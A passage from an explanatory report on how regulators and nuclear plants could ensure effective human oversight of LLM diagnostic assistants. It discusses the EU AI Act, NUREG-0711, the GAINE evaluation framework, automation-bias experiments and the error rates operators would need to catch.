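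Awareness is a weak requirement. The Berlin students had all been explicitly warned that the aid could fail, yet about three quarters of them followed its wrong diagnosis. A provider that met this part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual would be using the measure that had the least effect in the training experiments. The word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring the provider to show that people do catch errors, but Article 14 sets no test or pass mark for this.

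It is also unclear whether a diagnostic assistant counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That part of the list does not include chemical works, although AI in certain regulated products can count as high-risk by another route. For a power plant or water utility, the answer depends on whether the assistant is a safety component, which broadly means a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

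An assistant that schedules bearing replacements would probably fall outside this definition. One that advises operators on reactor cooling is more likely to fall within it, but its supplier could argue that it only gives advice and that separate shutdown systems keep the plant safe. If regulators accepted this argument, the duty to support effective oversight might not apply to the assistants with the most influence in an emergency.

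The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as water and electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw on the Act to outline four modes of oversight, which they assign to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of possible consequences. Their subject is embodied AI, meaning AI in machines that act in the physical world, but one of their arguments also applies to written diagnoses. They argue that AI built for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training. Operators also have the least time to check a diagnosis during a cascade, so a mode of oversight that works on an ordinary day may fail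 in an emergency.

### Nuclear regulators and tests with people

Nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring evidence of how well people perform with a system. The NRC's guide for reviewing control-room designs, NUREG-0711, relies mainly on integrated system validation, in which users work with the finished system and evaluators record how well they perform. A plant that put an LLM assistant into its control room could test it the same way, but the scenarios would have to include wrong diagnoses to show whether operators catch them.

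NUREG-0711 is not specific to AI, and the NRC's research on automation does not provide AI-specific rules. Watkins and colleagues' report carries a notice that it is not regulatory guidance, although NRC offices may use it when they consider whether to act. Attitudes are changing quickly, however. Bye recalls that three years ago nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, whereas regulators now discuss the subject at their own conferences.

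Two papers from PSAM, a safety assessment conference held in July 2026, propose ways to evaluate such systems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Idaho National Laboratory that divides the life of an LLM into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, developers can ask whether they built the system correctly, whether it works as intended and how it compares with others. Each question has an automatic test and a test with people, which gives 24 kinds of evaluation.

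Boring and colleagues argue for testing with people, citing MIRACLE, a small language model that searches and summarises nuclear regulatory documents. Evaluations of MIRACLE showed that a system can score well on automatic measures while people still have problems using and trusting it. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore cannot replace a trial with operators.

In many of the framework's tests with people, experts judge the LLM's output, but an expert with an hour to study a diagnosis may find an error that an operator would miss during an alarm flood. The framework does include trials with users on their actual tasks and periodic audits after deployment, but developers may skip evaluations they consider unnecessary for a low-risk use. It also doesn't yet specify what to measure or what result is good enough. Tests that use planted errors and measure hit rates and false-alarm rates would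 fit into it well.

Bye wants plants to decide early what the operator's role will be, then test people and AI together in a simulator before use. He distinguishes systems inside the control loop, where advice can affect the plant immediately, from maintenance tools, whose users have more time to think. Mistakes in maintenance can still leave a hidden weakness that surfaces only in an emergency. For the control room, he asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight.

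He also gives figures that show how much a plant could ask of a human check. AI engineers may be pleased with answers that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Suppose an LLM is wrong 6% of the time and the operator is the only safeguard. To reach one in a million, the operator could miss at most this share of the errors:

0.000001 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 0.000017, or one in 60,000

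Most of Bahner and colleagues' students followed the wrong diagnosis. Experienced operators may do far better, but no training programme will reduce their error rate to one in 60,000, and no plant could run enough simulator sessions to prove that rate. Bye proposes basing the safety claim on conventional protection systems that work whether or not the AI is right. A plant that does this still needs to know how often its operators catch a wrong diagnosis, because each one they miss places an extra demand on those systems.
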